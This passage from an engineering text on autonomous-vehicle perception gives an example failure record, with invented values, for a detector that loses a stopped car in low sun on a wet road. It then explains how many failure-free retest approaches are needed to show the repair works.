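Once engineers have confirmed a condition, they need a record that lets others reproduce the failure, judge its importance and check the repair. The table shows an example record for a stopped car in low sun, with invented values.

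| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Description | Sun less than 15° above the horizon and within 20° of the direction of travel, wet road, dark car stopped ahead; removing either the sun or the wet road restores detection; distance and traffic held constant; detector version 4.2 |
| Exposure | One such approach every 2,000 km within the ODD |
| Effect on vehicle behaviour | In 1% of approaches, the planner loses the car for 19 to 24 of 150 frames; collision possible at up to 28 km/h |
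| Countermeasure | Retrain on varied backlit vehicles; switch the function off in low sun until the retest succeeds |
| Retest | New recordings with the retrained detector, none of them used in training; repeat the tests for other known conditions |

The description includes the detector version because the result may not hold for the next version. Exposure has to be estimated for the whole combination of conditions because they may not occur independently.

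The retest is likely to cost the most. To show with 95% confidence that the new detector loses the car in fewer than 0.1% of approaches, engineers need 2,995 independent approaches with no failures. If ordinary driving produces one approach every 2,000 km, collecting that many would take about 6 million km. Engineers would therefore have to seek out the condition by driving west on wet evenings or placing a stopped car on a test track. They could use simulation only where they have checked that its glare affects the detector as real glare does.
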